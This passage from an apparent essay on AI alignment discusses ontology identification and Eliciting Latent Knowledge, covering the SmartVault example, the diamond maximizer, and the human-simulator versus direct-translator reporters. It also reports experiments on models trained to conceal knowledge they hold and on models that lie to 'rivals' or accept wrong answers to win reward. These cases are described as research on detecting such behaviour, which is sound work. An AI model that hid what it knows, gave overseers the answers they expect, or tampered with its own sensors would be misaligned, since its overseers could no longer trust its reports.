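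One breakdown concerns the shareholders. The share price is zero, so on the plain meaning of the instruction the AI has failed completely. But a high share price was only a way to make shareholders better off, and they may be better off anyway. The plan doesn't satisfy the instruction's wording but may serve its purpose, which is the reverse of the usual problem. Armstrong thinks this part is unexpected but not a moral surprise. One can try to value the bears and compare that with the lost shares. If a shareholder lost $10,000 in stock but would refuse $15,000 for the bear, that is at least a start. Someone would still need to check whether the AI made the comparison sensibly.

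The other breakdown concerns the bears, since most people have never had to consider whether it is wrong to make a semi-sentient companion from human tissue and give it away. Armstrong feels uneasy, notes that people keep pets, and says he would need to know more about whether the bears can suffer and what they want. Knowing those facts would settle some of the uncertainty, but it would still be hard to say whether the company had harmed a bear. The bear exists only because of the plan, so the comparison with the life it would otherwise have had fails, as it did for Ben. The bear also could not have consented to being made, though no child can either.

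Armstrong calls both breakdowns model splintering, his term for features or concepts that break down when one model of the world replaces another, but they call for different responses. The company can ask its shareholders whether they would rather have the bears or the money, and their answer matters a great deal because the instruction was for their benefit. The shareholders have no special authority on whether anyone should make such bears, and they have an obvious reason to say yes.

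## The view that the words have right answers which must be translated

People who hold the translation view think many cases are less puzzling than they look. For example, the SmartVault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. Either it is or it isn't, whatever the camera shows, and the predictor has some information about which. On this view, the owner's word refers to something in the world, and something in the system's model corresponds to it. The remaining problem is to find that counterpart, which is called ontology identification.

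This view doesn't require the AI to think the way people do. A physicist can describe a room in terms of fields and particles without mentioning a chair, but there is still a fact about whether the room contains one.

### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer, a thought experiment from alignment research, shows why finding the counterpart is hard even when the goal has no moral content. It imagines a program with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal was chosen to be easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

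Suppose the programmers give the program a model of physics in which atoms are the basic objects. They write a rule that counts the objects of type "carbon" that have four carbon neighbors. The program then runs experiments and discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no objects of type "carbon". The rule still runs, but it returns zero for every plan because there is nothing to count.

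The program might keep acting instead of stopping. If it still gives the old physics a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, its plans differ in score only in that case, so it would choose whichever plan would make the most diamond if the old physics were true.

Chemists had no such trouble when they learned that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and that a bond is a sharing of electrons. The same stones still counted as diamonds. This is the translation view's model of success, because the old word had a right application in the new physics and people found it. But the programmers can't write "carbon means six protons" before they know about protons, and they need a program that can handle discoveries nobody has made yet.

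If the goal is defined by camera images, a program could meet it by hanging a picture of a diamond in front of its own camera. This shortcut is tempting because the definition still applies when the program's model of physics changes.

### Mapping a new model onto an old one

De Blanc (2011) made an early attempt to automate the repair in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In the paper, an ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal has no clear meaning in the new model.

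The goal is a function U that scores every state of the old model. The method builds a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's, then translates each new state *s* and scores it as U(φ(*s*)). Some new states may not match any single old state, so φ can divide one among several, for instance half to one and half to another.

To find φ, the method ignores the names of the states and looks only at how they behave. It also builds a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes from old to new. One can then start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, this roundabout prediction should be close to the one the new model makes directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A computer adjusts both maps to make the following total as small as it can:

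Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same two terms with the models swapped

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new predictions of what action *x* does, A₀ and A₁ are the predicted sensor readings, and D is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The paper tries this on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor and each place next to an end with its old equivalent. It divided the middle place almost evenly between the two old interior places. The right end of the new corridor therefore scores 1 and every other place scores 0, as most people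 would expect.

de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones.

The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached the goal. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third place from the left. In the old corridor that was also the second place from the right, but in the new corridor these are different places. The map the program found gives a score of 1 to the second place from the right and 0.496 to the third from the left, so the agent would go to the second from the right. This is fine if the programmer wanted the agent close to the right-hand exit, but wrong if the programmer was counting paces from a door on the left. We can't tell from the structure of the two models which the programmer meant, and the programmer may never have thought about it.

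### Christiano's correspondence

The agent in the corridor translates between two models that somebody has written down. With a trained AI system, one model is in a person's head and the other is encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Paul Christiano formalized this harder problem before he wrote the ELK report with Cotra and Xu.

In his account, the human model has a set S of possible courses of events, described in human terms such as which objects there are and how they move. It also has a probability P for each course of events and a function O that gives what the camera would show. The AI's model has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′. The correspondence *c* takes each course of events in the AI's terms to one in human terms. It might group particles into objects, or sort plants into the kinds people have names for.

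Suppose the camera delivers some footage ω and the owner asks a question *q*. Christiano compares two ways of answering:

Intended answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω)))

Rival answer = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω))

The system produces the intended answer by working out from the footage, in its own terms, what is probably happening, then translating this into human terms and reading off the answer. For the rival answer, it works out what a person would conclude from the same footage. The rival never uses *c*, and what the AI understands about the world affects that answer only if it shows up in the footage.

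Three versions of the robbery show how the two compare.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Intended answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | The diamond | Safe | Safe |
| The thief hangs a picture in front of the camera, and it slips | A crooked picture | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief feeds the camera a perfect image | The diamond | Stolen | Safe |

People can label the first two cases reliably, so the training data contains cases like these, and both ways of answering score perfectly on them. The two ways differ only in the third case, where the owner most needs help and someone who sees only the footage can't label it correctly.

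Christiano worried that training might favor the rival. Writing out the intended method would require specifying *c*, which could be enormously complicated, whereas the rival needs only the human model.

Christiano also looked for a property that would distinguish the correspondence *c* from its rival without labels. In the AI's model, a perfect fake is presumably close to slightly imperfect fakes. *c* should map all of them to "stolen", while the rival jumps from "safe" to "stolen" as soon as a fake is flawed enough for a person to notice. Training could in principle penalize such jumps. Christiano found the idea appealing but could not make it work, because it is very hard to say which states are close together in a model that nobody can read.

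### The direct translator and the human simulator

The ELK report describes the same choice in terms of the parts of a trained system. The predictor forecasts the footage. Developers add a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently, for example about scenes where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers with the camera in obvious ways. They hope it will then answer harder questions honestly.

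Christiano and colleagues simplify the problem by supposing that the predictor and the humans both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones and answers from those. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person watching would believe.

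These two reporters perform equally well in training if the labels are perfect. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces those mistakes while training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

Better labels help up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the footage truthfully, which would expose a reporter that copies the observer. But a reporter that checks for every trick a human operator might think of would get these labels right too. It would fail only on tricks that depend on something no human understands, and the training data contains none of these. For example, the AI might use an obscure property of transistors to corrupt a computer's memory.

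AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, but that may be expensive. The report compares this to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might cost much less than training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does.

For this reason, the three researchers also looked for ways to favor the direct translator based on its internal workings. They played a game in which one person proposes a training strategy and another tries to describe a situation where it produces a bad reporter. The situation has to be coherent, but it doesn't have to be likely. The counterexamples below therefore show that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but they provide little evidence about how often it would fail in practice.

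### Penalizing complexity

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world. A direct translator seems simpler, because it needs only a translation for each human concept. Developers could therefore penalize complexity during training and hope that this produces the direct translator.

It loses if the entries are long enough. The report shows this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with three live neighbors comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

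In this example, the grid is the entire physical world. The predictor has learned the rules and tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They have concluded from how the counts change that their world contains several types of object. An object of type D, for example, has five live cells and drifts diagonally. If one is at (4, 10) at step 30, the people expect it to be at (5, 11) at step 34.

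To answer whether there is a D at a certain place, the direct translator needs an exact definition of a D as an arrangement of cells, so that it can search the predictor's grid for one. The human simulator needs the people's beliefs about objects, including how large they are, how they move and where they come from.

A D with five cells has a short dictionary entry. But if each object people recognize consists of a billion cells, the translator has to store a billion positions for each type of object, while the belief "it drifts diagonally" stays about as short as before. As objects get larger, the dictionary can become longer than the encyclopedia, and the penalty then favors the human simulator.

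Christiano and colleagues admit that this kind of gap can't grow forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. How much it matters probably depends on the concept. A diamond is a repeating pattern of atoms, so its entry stays short however large the stone is, but nobody has a comparably short description of a robber in terms of atoms.

### Penalizing computation

The human simulator also seems to need more computation. It has to run inference in the human model to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. So developers could penalize reporters that take a long time to answer.

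The counterexample again makes the predictor very large. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ variables, and the translator has to check one percent of them to answer a question, which takes 100 billion steps. If the human simulator needs a billion steps, it is a hundred times faster, and it needs no more steps when the predictor grows. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid, while the simulator works with coarse counts.

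The researchers acknowledge that this counterexample is less convincing than the one about complexity. Reasoning perfectly through a realistic human model would take an impossible amount of computing, so the simulator needs little computing only if the training questions are fairly easy. With harder questions, honesty might take less computing than simulation, since the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But some hard questions wouldn't help, such as one about the contents of an encrypted message, which neither reporter could answer. The researchers left open whether a suitable set of questions exists.

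They were moderately hopeful. In December 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

### Making the answers come out true

An objection from logic is that even if developers could guarantee that a reporter translates from the predictor's variables, it might still translate them wrongly.

In logic, an interpretation assigns each word in a set of sentences to something in a chosen domain, which makes each sentence true or false. Training a reporter can then be seen as searching for an interpretation that assigns the labelers' words to the predictor's variables and makes their answers true. There may be many such interpretations. One assigns "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to keep track of diamonds, but another might assign it to the part that keeps track of eggs, if that fits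 the answers.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose people label 20 yes-or-no questions, and the predictor has 10¹³ variables that each behave like an independent coin toss. There are about a million possible patterns of 20 answers, so roughly ten million variables will match the labels by luck. With 100 labeled questions, almost certainly none will. Real variables are not independent, and a reporter can combine them, but more labels should remove most coincidences.

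More labels do not help against a reporter that builds its interpretation to fit whatever the labeler would say. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes all of them true, and logicians know how to build such interpretations. A reporter could predict the labeler's answers and then interpret the predictor's variables in a way that makes those answers true. This would formally count as translation, but the reporter would give the same answers as a human simulator. When people translate between human languages, speakers of either language can object that they meant something else, but there is no such check on how a reporter interprets the predictor.

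One reply is that developers could instead train the reporter on the judgments of interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a neural network do. The researchers could also follow each part from the moment it forms. The name "Neptune" refers to a certain planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them. Similarly, if researchers see a part of the network form just as diamonds first appear in the training data, they have a reason to connect it with the word "diamond" that doesn't depend on anyone's labels being true. However, the reporter would also learn the researchers' systematic mistakes.

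Another idea in the ELK report that bears on the objection is to penalize reporters that would work equally well with many different predictors. Suppose a translator detects a diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 are equal. If those variables are scrambled, it will produce gibberish, while a human simulator will still work as long as the footage stays the same. However, a bad reporter could store a description of its predictor and output nonsense whenever it is paired with a different one, to avoid the penalty. This is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, and the rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines.

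The objection doesn't refute the main claim of the translation view, because it assumes that one interpretation is right. But it means that agreement with human labels is weak evidence of having found that interpretation.

### When there is no answer to translate into

The correspondence *c* always returns some state of the human model. This works when a thief has taken the diamond, but when the diamond is dust, *c* must still return either "in the vault" or "not in the vault", and nothing the AI knows makes either answer correct.

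Christiano considered a milder case, in which Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, and someone asks whether she is sick. He was unsure whether *c* should count this as "sick" or "not sick", and thought it would be better for the AI to explain the situation. He didn't think safety depended on it. The ELK report leaves out such cases by restricting itself to clear-cut questions, which is known as narrow elicitation.

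A correct translation can leave out what matters. In 1763 people used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which nobody could yet tell apart. Suppose an owner at that time has a lump of jadeite, and an AI system's plan would turn it into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade will still be in the vault, "yes" is the right answer in the owner's language. But the owner's descendants may turn out to need jadeite, and nobody in 1763 could have asked the question that would have revealed its loss.

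A more careful reporter could consider the ways people might later refine the word "jade" and work out the answer under each. The answer is yes if the word covers both minerals and no if it covers only jadeite. Because the answers differ, the reporter would warn the owner that a plain "yes" leaves something out. The same test would flag the diamond dust case, since "diamond" could come to mean either the stone or its carbon.

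Such warnings would be very useful, but they wouldn't tell the owner which refinement to adopt. A highly capable system might also trigger them so often that the owner could approve hardly any of its plans. The reporter could avoid this by choosing a refinement itself and answering accordingly, but the owner would then hear a familiar word without realizing that its meaning had changed.

Even the diamond maximizer runs into this problem. Some carbon atoms have eight neutrons instead of the usual six, and they slowly decay into nitrogen. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have intended to include or exclude these atoms. A defender of the translation view can reply that "six protons" was the right translation, because an atom's chemistry depends almost entirely on its protons. That seems plausible for carbon, where one grouping is much more useful to chemists than the alternatives.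 It is harder to think of an equivalent for "harm" in the case of Ana, the heart patient whose nurse's visits were replaced by a bracelet. A system could have complete information about her health and still have to choose between two baselines for measuring harm.

A human concept may also have no counterpart in the AI's model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which restates ELK using causal diagrams, raises the question of what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's own model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI system models viruses. They would like the system to say that miasma was present if ten guests fall ill after a party, because something real produced the pattern that people explain by miasma, but to say that it was absent if someone poisoned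 the guests one by one.

Those answers seem sensible. But suppose the guests caught the virus from a shared spoon. The illness would then have spread in the way people associate with miasma, but not through the air. According to the report, clarifying what the system should say about miasma is a job for philosophy, not machine learning.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on ELK tests existing language models instead of seeking a worst-case guarantee. This work has repeatedly found that a model can carry information its answers don't reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying knowledge of it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective way to extract such secrets was to write the first few words of the model's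 reply and let it continue. *MechELK* (2026), which searches a model's internal activity, reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

Establishing what a method has found is harder. Researchers often use a probe, a simple formula fitted to labeled examples to detect a property in a model's internal activity. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can look perfect and still measure the wrong thing.

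In this experiment, a model is given a secret bit, either 0 or 1. It should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. The true bit and the answer the task calls for always differ with rivals but always match with allies, so a probe fitted only on conversations with allies might be tracking either. After training, Google's Gemma-2-9B model gave rivals the false bit every time.

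A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case where the bit is 1 above a random case where it is 0. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe fitted only on allies scored an average of 0.006 with rivals, so its rankings were almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The model still encoded the bit's true value, but the first probe's readings followed the answer the task called for. In another comparison, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model, two probes both scored perfectly with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

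This closely resembles the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator, although the misleading alternative here is the answer the task calls for rather than a human's belief. It confirms that two readings can agree completely in familiar cases and be opposites elsewhere. The remedy is less encouraging, because it used correct labels for the conversations in which the model lied, which the SmartVault's owner doesn't have. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may just have read a stored copy of it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that probes for truth may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than to what the model believes.

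Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to do without correct feedback by telling the model how unreliable the feedback was. They asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were right. The model got 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the imaginary judge was. With a suggestible judge, it therefore scored more by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting them.

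In some runs, each prompt included a label giving the judge's suggestibility. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0 percent, which described a stricter judge than any in training. The model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent after training without labels and 47.6 percent after training with shuffled labels. Six of the nine runs with correct labels worked well, but the other three left the model about as agreeable as it had been at the start.

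This mildly supports the translation view, since a model that had encountered only fallible judges could often infer what a better one would reward. But the task was adding single digits, and Harris and colleagues knew exactly how their judges went wrong. The vault's owner could write "a judge whom no camera trick can fool", but we don't yet know whether a model would respond correctly to that label in a task that people can't check.

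*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to build the distinction between what is true and what somebody would say into the system's language. People could phrase a question to the predictor as a plain statement of fact or as a statement about what somebody would say, and only the second would be a question about a human's opinion. According to the paper, this covers only beliefs the system can put into words.

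The experiment most relevant to unsettled cases is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a model without correct labels for the hard questions. Some of these methods look for a consistent pattern in how the model represents true and false statements. Others train on easy questions, in the hope that what is learned carries over to hard ones. The experiment used two versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, so newer models might do better.

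The methods often found a consistent pattern other than truth. On school mathematics problems, adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, while adding extra punctuation usually changed it by less than five. When the researchers asked for the factual correctness of political statements, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The logician's objection predicts this sort of mistake, because political leaning is a real feature that the model represents clearly, and only the word "correct" rules it out.

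Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematics problems with claims about what society ought to do. A good method would give solutions to the mathematics problems very high or very low scores and put the political claims in between. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A share near 50 percent means that a method's scores were about as extreme for the political claims as for the mathematics. Some methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but no method that worked without correct labels for the hard questions reached 60 percent.

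A political claim differs somewhat from an unsettled case, because many people believe that political claims have right answers. The researchers also concede that the mixture was artificial. Still, a reporter should at least treat unsettled questions differently from settled ones. A reporter that relied on these methods might tell the owner that the dust is a diamond as confidently as it says that cut glass is not.

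## The view that capable AI systems will share human concepts

Translation would be much easier if AI systems formed nearly the same concepts as people, and according to the convergence view, they often will. The best-known version of this view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In this hypothesis, an abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that keeps only the information relevant far away. A liter of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, but someone across the kitchen who wants tea needs to know little more than how much water there is and how hot it is. Wentworth points out that science could hardly work if such short summaries didn't usually exist. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and very different minds will form approximately the same ones.

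The main argument for this view is that human concepts are an efficient way to make predictions. No mind can keep track of 10²⁵ molecules, and the exact position of any one of them soon stops making a predictable difference to anything else. A person or a neural network that has to predict what happens in a kitchen will therefore do well to track temperature.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what a word could mean before they hear it. Neural networks seem to contain internal representations of many human concepts, and engineers have merged different networks into one that works. The evidence from merging is weaker than it sounds, because the merged models have often been copies of one parent model with different further training. Experiments are needed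 to determine how far the match with human concepts holds outside familiar cases.

An AI system can share a human concept without sharing human motives, since a poisoner needs the concept of harm as much as a doctor does. A system that shared a human concept exactly would also share its gaps. If a machine in 1900 had learned "mother" just as people then used it, it would have been no better than they were at deciding who the mother is in a surrogate pregnancy. Convergence between AI and human concepts helps with an unsettled case only if something about the world makes one way of extending the concept better than the others.

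### Lewis on eligible meanings

The philosopher David Lewis made a claim of this sort about meaning, in reply to an argument by Hilary Putnam about human language that closely resembles the objection to trained reporters. Putnam argued that even an ideal theory is true under countless different ways of matching its words to things. A speaker can't solve this by announcing which way she has in mind, because her announcement can be reinterpreted too.

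Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, agreed that speakers cannot fix their meanings alone, and looked for the missing constraint in the world. Some properties are more natural than others, which means roughly that the things sharing them really are alike. Being negatively charged, for example, is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon (Dorr and Hawthorne, *Naturalness*). The more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what a word means. Things with clear boundaries are also more eligible, so it is easier to refer to a cat called Bruce than to the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him.

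Eligibility matters most in cases that past use does not settle. Lewis discussed a puzzle that Saul Kripke had found in Wittgenstein. Suppose a pupil has never added or thought about a number above 1,000. Her sums so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition unless one of the numbers is above 1,000, in which case the answer is 5. The puzzle is whether she should write 1,500 or 5 for 1,200 + 300 if she goes on as she meant to.

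Lewis's answer is 1,500, because the pupil means addition unless something she says or thinks favors quaddition. Addition is more natural because it treats all numbers alike, while quaddition needs an extra clause.

By the same reasoning, the word "carbon", as the diamond maximizer's programmers used it, would already have covered carbon atoms with eight neutrons. Their use of the word fits both "an atom with six protons" and "an atom with six protons, unless it has eight neutrons". Nothing in their use called for the exception in the second definition, so the first is the better interpretation.

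Lewis's account has much less clear implications for Ana, the heart patient who was given a bracelet in place of her nurse's visits. "Worse off than with no care" and "worse off than with the care she had been getting" are both fairly simple comparisons, and neither seems to be the other with an odd exception added. If they also fit past use equally well, eligibility does not help choose between them.

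*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* suggests dealing with near ties by ranking candidate concepts by how strongly learning algorithms favor them, with more weight given to efficient algorithms, and by how simply they are represented in the most efficient models of the world. We should then expect AI systems to use the top-ranked concept. This might predict which baseline a system would adopt for Ana, but the hospital would still have to ask whether it was the right one. Critics of the hypothesis doubt that the ranking would be the same for every observer (see *Abstractions are not Natural*). For example, an accountant's and a patient's short summaries of what the hospital did may both be good but leave out different things.

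Lewis treated naturalness as part of what makes a thought about one thing and not another. He explicitly denied that his principle was a fact of psychology, and he wasn't predicting what minds would learn. Brian Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, argues that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory of meaning only through his theory of rationality. According to Drobňák (2017), Weatherson understands naturalness as the amount of evidence a person needs to form a belief. On this reading, Lewis's view is close to the point about babies, since natural properties would be the ones a rational learner picks up quickly. But a network that trains on trillions of words has less need than a child to learn from few examples, so it may learn properties that a person would need far too much evidence to pick up.

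Eligibility also does not protect the SmartVault's owner from a human simulator, the reporter that gives the answers a person would believe. Whenever a thief fools the camera, the simulator's answers match what someone watching the video would think is in the vault, not what is actually there. What is in the vault may well be the more natural subject, but this mismatch is the kind of positive evidence that defeats Lewis's presumption.

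### A theorem about two models

Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model. The result doesn't depend on any theory of meaning.

A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent. Somebody draws a coin and tosses it ten times on Monday and ten times on Tuesday. Alice explains the results by which coin was drawn. Bob doesn't think in terms of two kinds of coin, and explains the results by how far the metal is bent and in which direction. They make the same predictions about the tosses using different hidden variables (latents). Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, but she can't see inside his model.

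Let X₁ be Monday's tosses, X₂ Tuesday's tosses and Λ a hidden variable. Two conditions matter:

Independence: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Recovery: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

A natural latent is a variable that meets both the independence condition and the recovery condition. Independence means that anyone who knows the variable can learn nothing more about Tuesday's tosses from Monday's. Recovery means that anyone can work out the variable from either day's tosses alone.

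The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the predictions and that both of their variables meet the independence condition. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part holds because either day's tosses are enough to identify the coin, so the two days share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must include which coin it was. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use Monday's tosses themselves as his hidden variable, which trivially meets the independence condition, or he could use Tuesday's. Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must be recoverable from each day alone. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, and they differ only in labeling.

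### How error enters

Real variables seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fall short. They count uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose that each part of the data alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, and that the two parts still share ε_med bits of information once Bob's variable is known. Then

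uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In the example, ten tosses nearly always identify the coin. They leave about 0.0027 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all of it from days with four, five or six heads. If Bob's variable fully explains what the two days have in common, it determines Alice's to within 0.0054 bits.

Now suppose one coin lands heads 51 percent of the time and the other 49 percent. Ten tosses give almost no information about which coin it is, and the bound rises to about 2 bits. A bound that high guarantees nothing, because Alice started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

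Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The first batch determines the majority Carol noted exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, and a more careful count of the errors halves this bound.

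Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up roughly 6 percent of the possibilities. For a coin in the middle of that range, even someone who knows the bias can do little better than guess which side will come up most often. The average uncertainty is small because most coins have a bias far from one half.

The majority is not a natural latent. Someone who knows only that most of the tosses were heads doesn't know how strongly the coin favors heads, and the two batches still share about 3 bits of information about that. But the bias still determines the majority, because this part of the proof requires independence only of the variable one translates from and recovery only of the variable one translates to. Words such as "harm", which are much coarser than the facts they summarize, therefore need only meet the recovery condition to have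 a guaranteed counterpart, as long as the AI's own variables explain what the parts of the data have in common.

### What "harm" and "consent" would have to meet

Some concepts do well on this test. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, since almost any sizable chunk of the gas gives the same reading, and widely separated chunks are otherwise unrelated. An ordinary injury, such as a broken leg, is also a good candidate. The break shows up on an X-ray, in the patient's limp and in what she tells her family, so a system that could explain how these are related would have to represent the break in some form.

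"Harm" inherits this when it means injury, but Ana has no injury. Her medical readings are better than they would be without care, so anyone who saw only those would conclude that the bracelet helped her, while someone who heard only her complaint about losing the visits would conclude that the hospital had harmed her. If the hospital had promised her the visits, its contract, the nurse's calendar and Ana's account would all have pointed to the same baseline. The hospital made no such promise, so different parts of the record suggest different answers, and the recovery condition fails.

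"Consent" can fail in a less obvious way. People can usually tell whether a patient consented from the hospital's file and from how the patient behaves afterwards, because someone who was tricked or pressured tends to complain. The AI system persuaded Maria to join a drug trial with an honest letter chosen for its effect on her. Her file is perfect, and she may well be content afterwards. Both sources then show that she signed, understood the risks and didn't object later, and these facts should translate very well. But whether she agreed voluntarily depends partly on the thousands of letters the system drafted and didn't send, which can't be learned from either source.

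The error is also an average over the cases the agents expect. Suppose "consent" can be recovered perfectly except in one case in a million, where it is as uncertain as a coin toss. Those cases add only a millionth of a bit to the error. But a system that searches for the letter most likely to get a yes may produce such cases every day. The search changes the mix of cases, and the bound holds only for the mix that Alice and Bob assumed.

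The assumption that the agents make the same predictions is also hard to satisfy when one is much more capable than the other. They need to agree only about the two parts of the data in question, but the SmartVault's owner and the predictor may disagree about those parts if a thief has found a trick that no human understands.

Even where every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Finding it may still be impractical, just as the product of two large primes determines both primes but finding them can take an impractical amount of computing. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to do the hard work of matching words to natural latents. Their argument that minds will use natural latents, rather than just contain enough information to reconstruct them, rests more on intuition than on proof. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains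 what the parts have in common, so it should suit a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from every part, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons apply much more clearly to a concept like "temperature" than to one like "voluntary".

### Concepts that people don't have

An AI system might also form concepts that match nothing in human thought. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. It could also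 fit none of the categories people have, in which case they would struggle even to say what kind of thing they were looking for.

In that example, people at least know that the system is sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever give a more extreme example of a mapmaking system that is free to redesign its methods. It might adopt increasingly strange geometries and combine distances, dates and political relations in one set of symbols, until nobody could recognize the result as a map.

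An AI system's fluent English doesn't establish that it shares human concepts. When a system prints "Lucie is high risk", something has to make those words mean that Lucie is high risk, and Cappelen and Dever argue that the usual explanations of meaning may not apply to AI. For instance, if a speaker's intentions give words their meaning, a system with no intentions needs a different account. They discuss GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Later models use human words far more skillfully, which makes shared meanings more plausible. But a model with slightly different concepts would likely show the same skill in familiar conversations if its concepts agreed with ours on nearly all familiar cases.

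Cappelen and Dever apply this to the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. The law uses human concepts of injury and harm, so nobody can give it as it stands to a system that lacks those concepts.

The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it guarantees translation in only one direction. If Alice is the human and Bob the AI, Bob's variable determines Alice's, but Bob may have any number of concepts that Alice can't express. The data-mining system could use its strange category and still contain all the information needed to work out who has influenza. So a system can have alien concepts and still follow a human rule. The danger is greatest for words that fail the recovery condition, and Ana's case suggests that "harm" is sometimes one of them.

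### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about communicating with such systems. They regard current systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien" because people build AI for human purposes, such as telling malignant tumors from benign ones. They propose two remedies for cases where translation fails because no human content is the same as the AI's.

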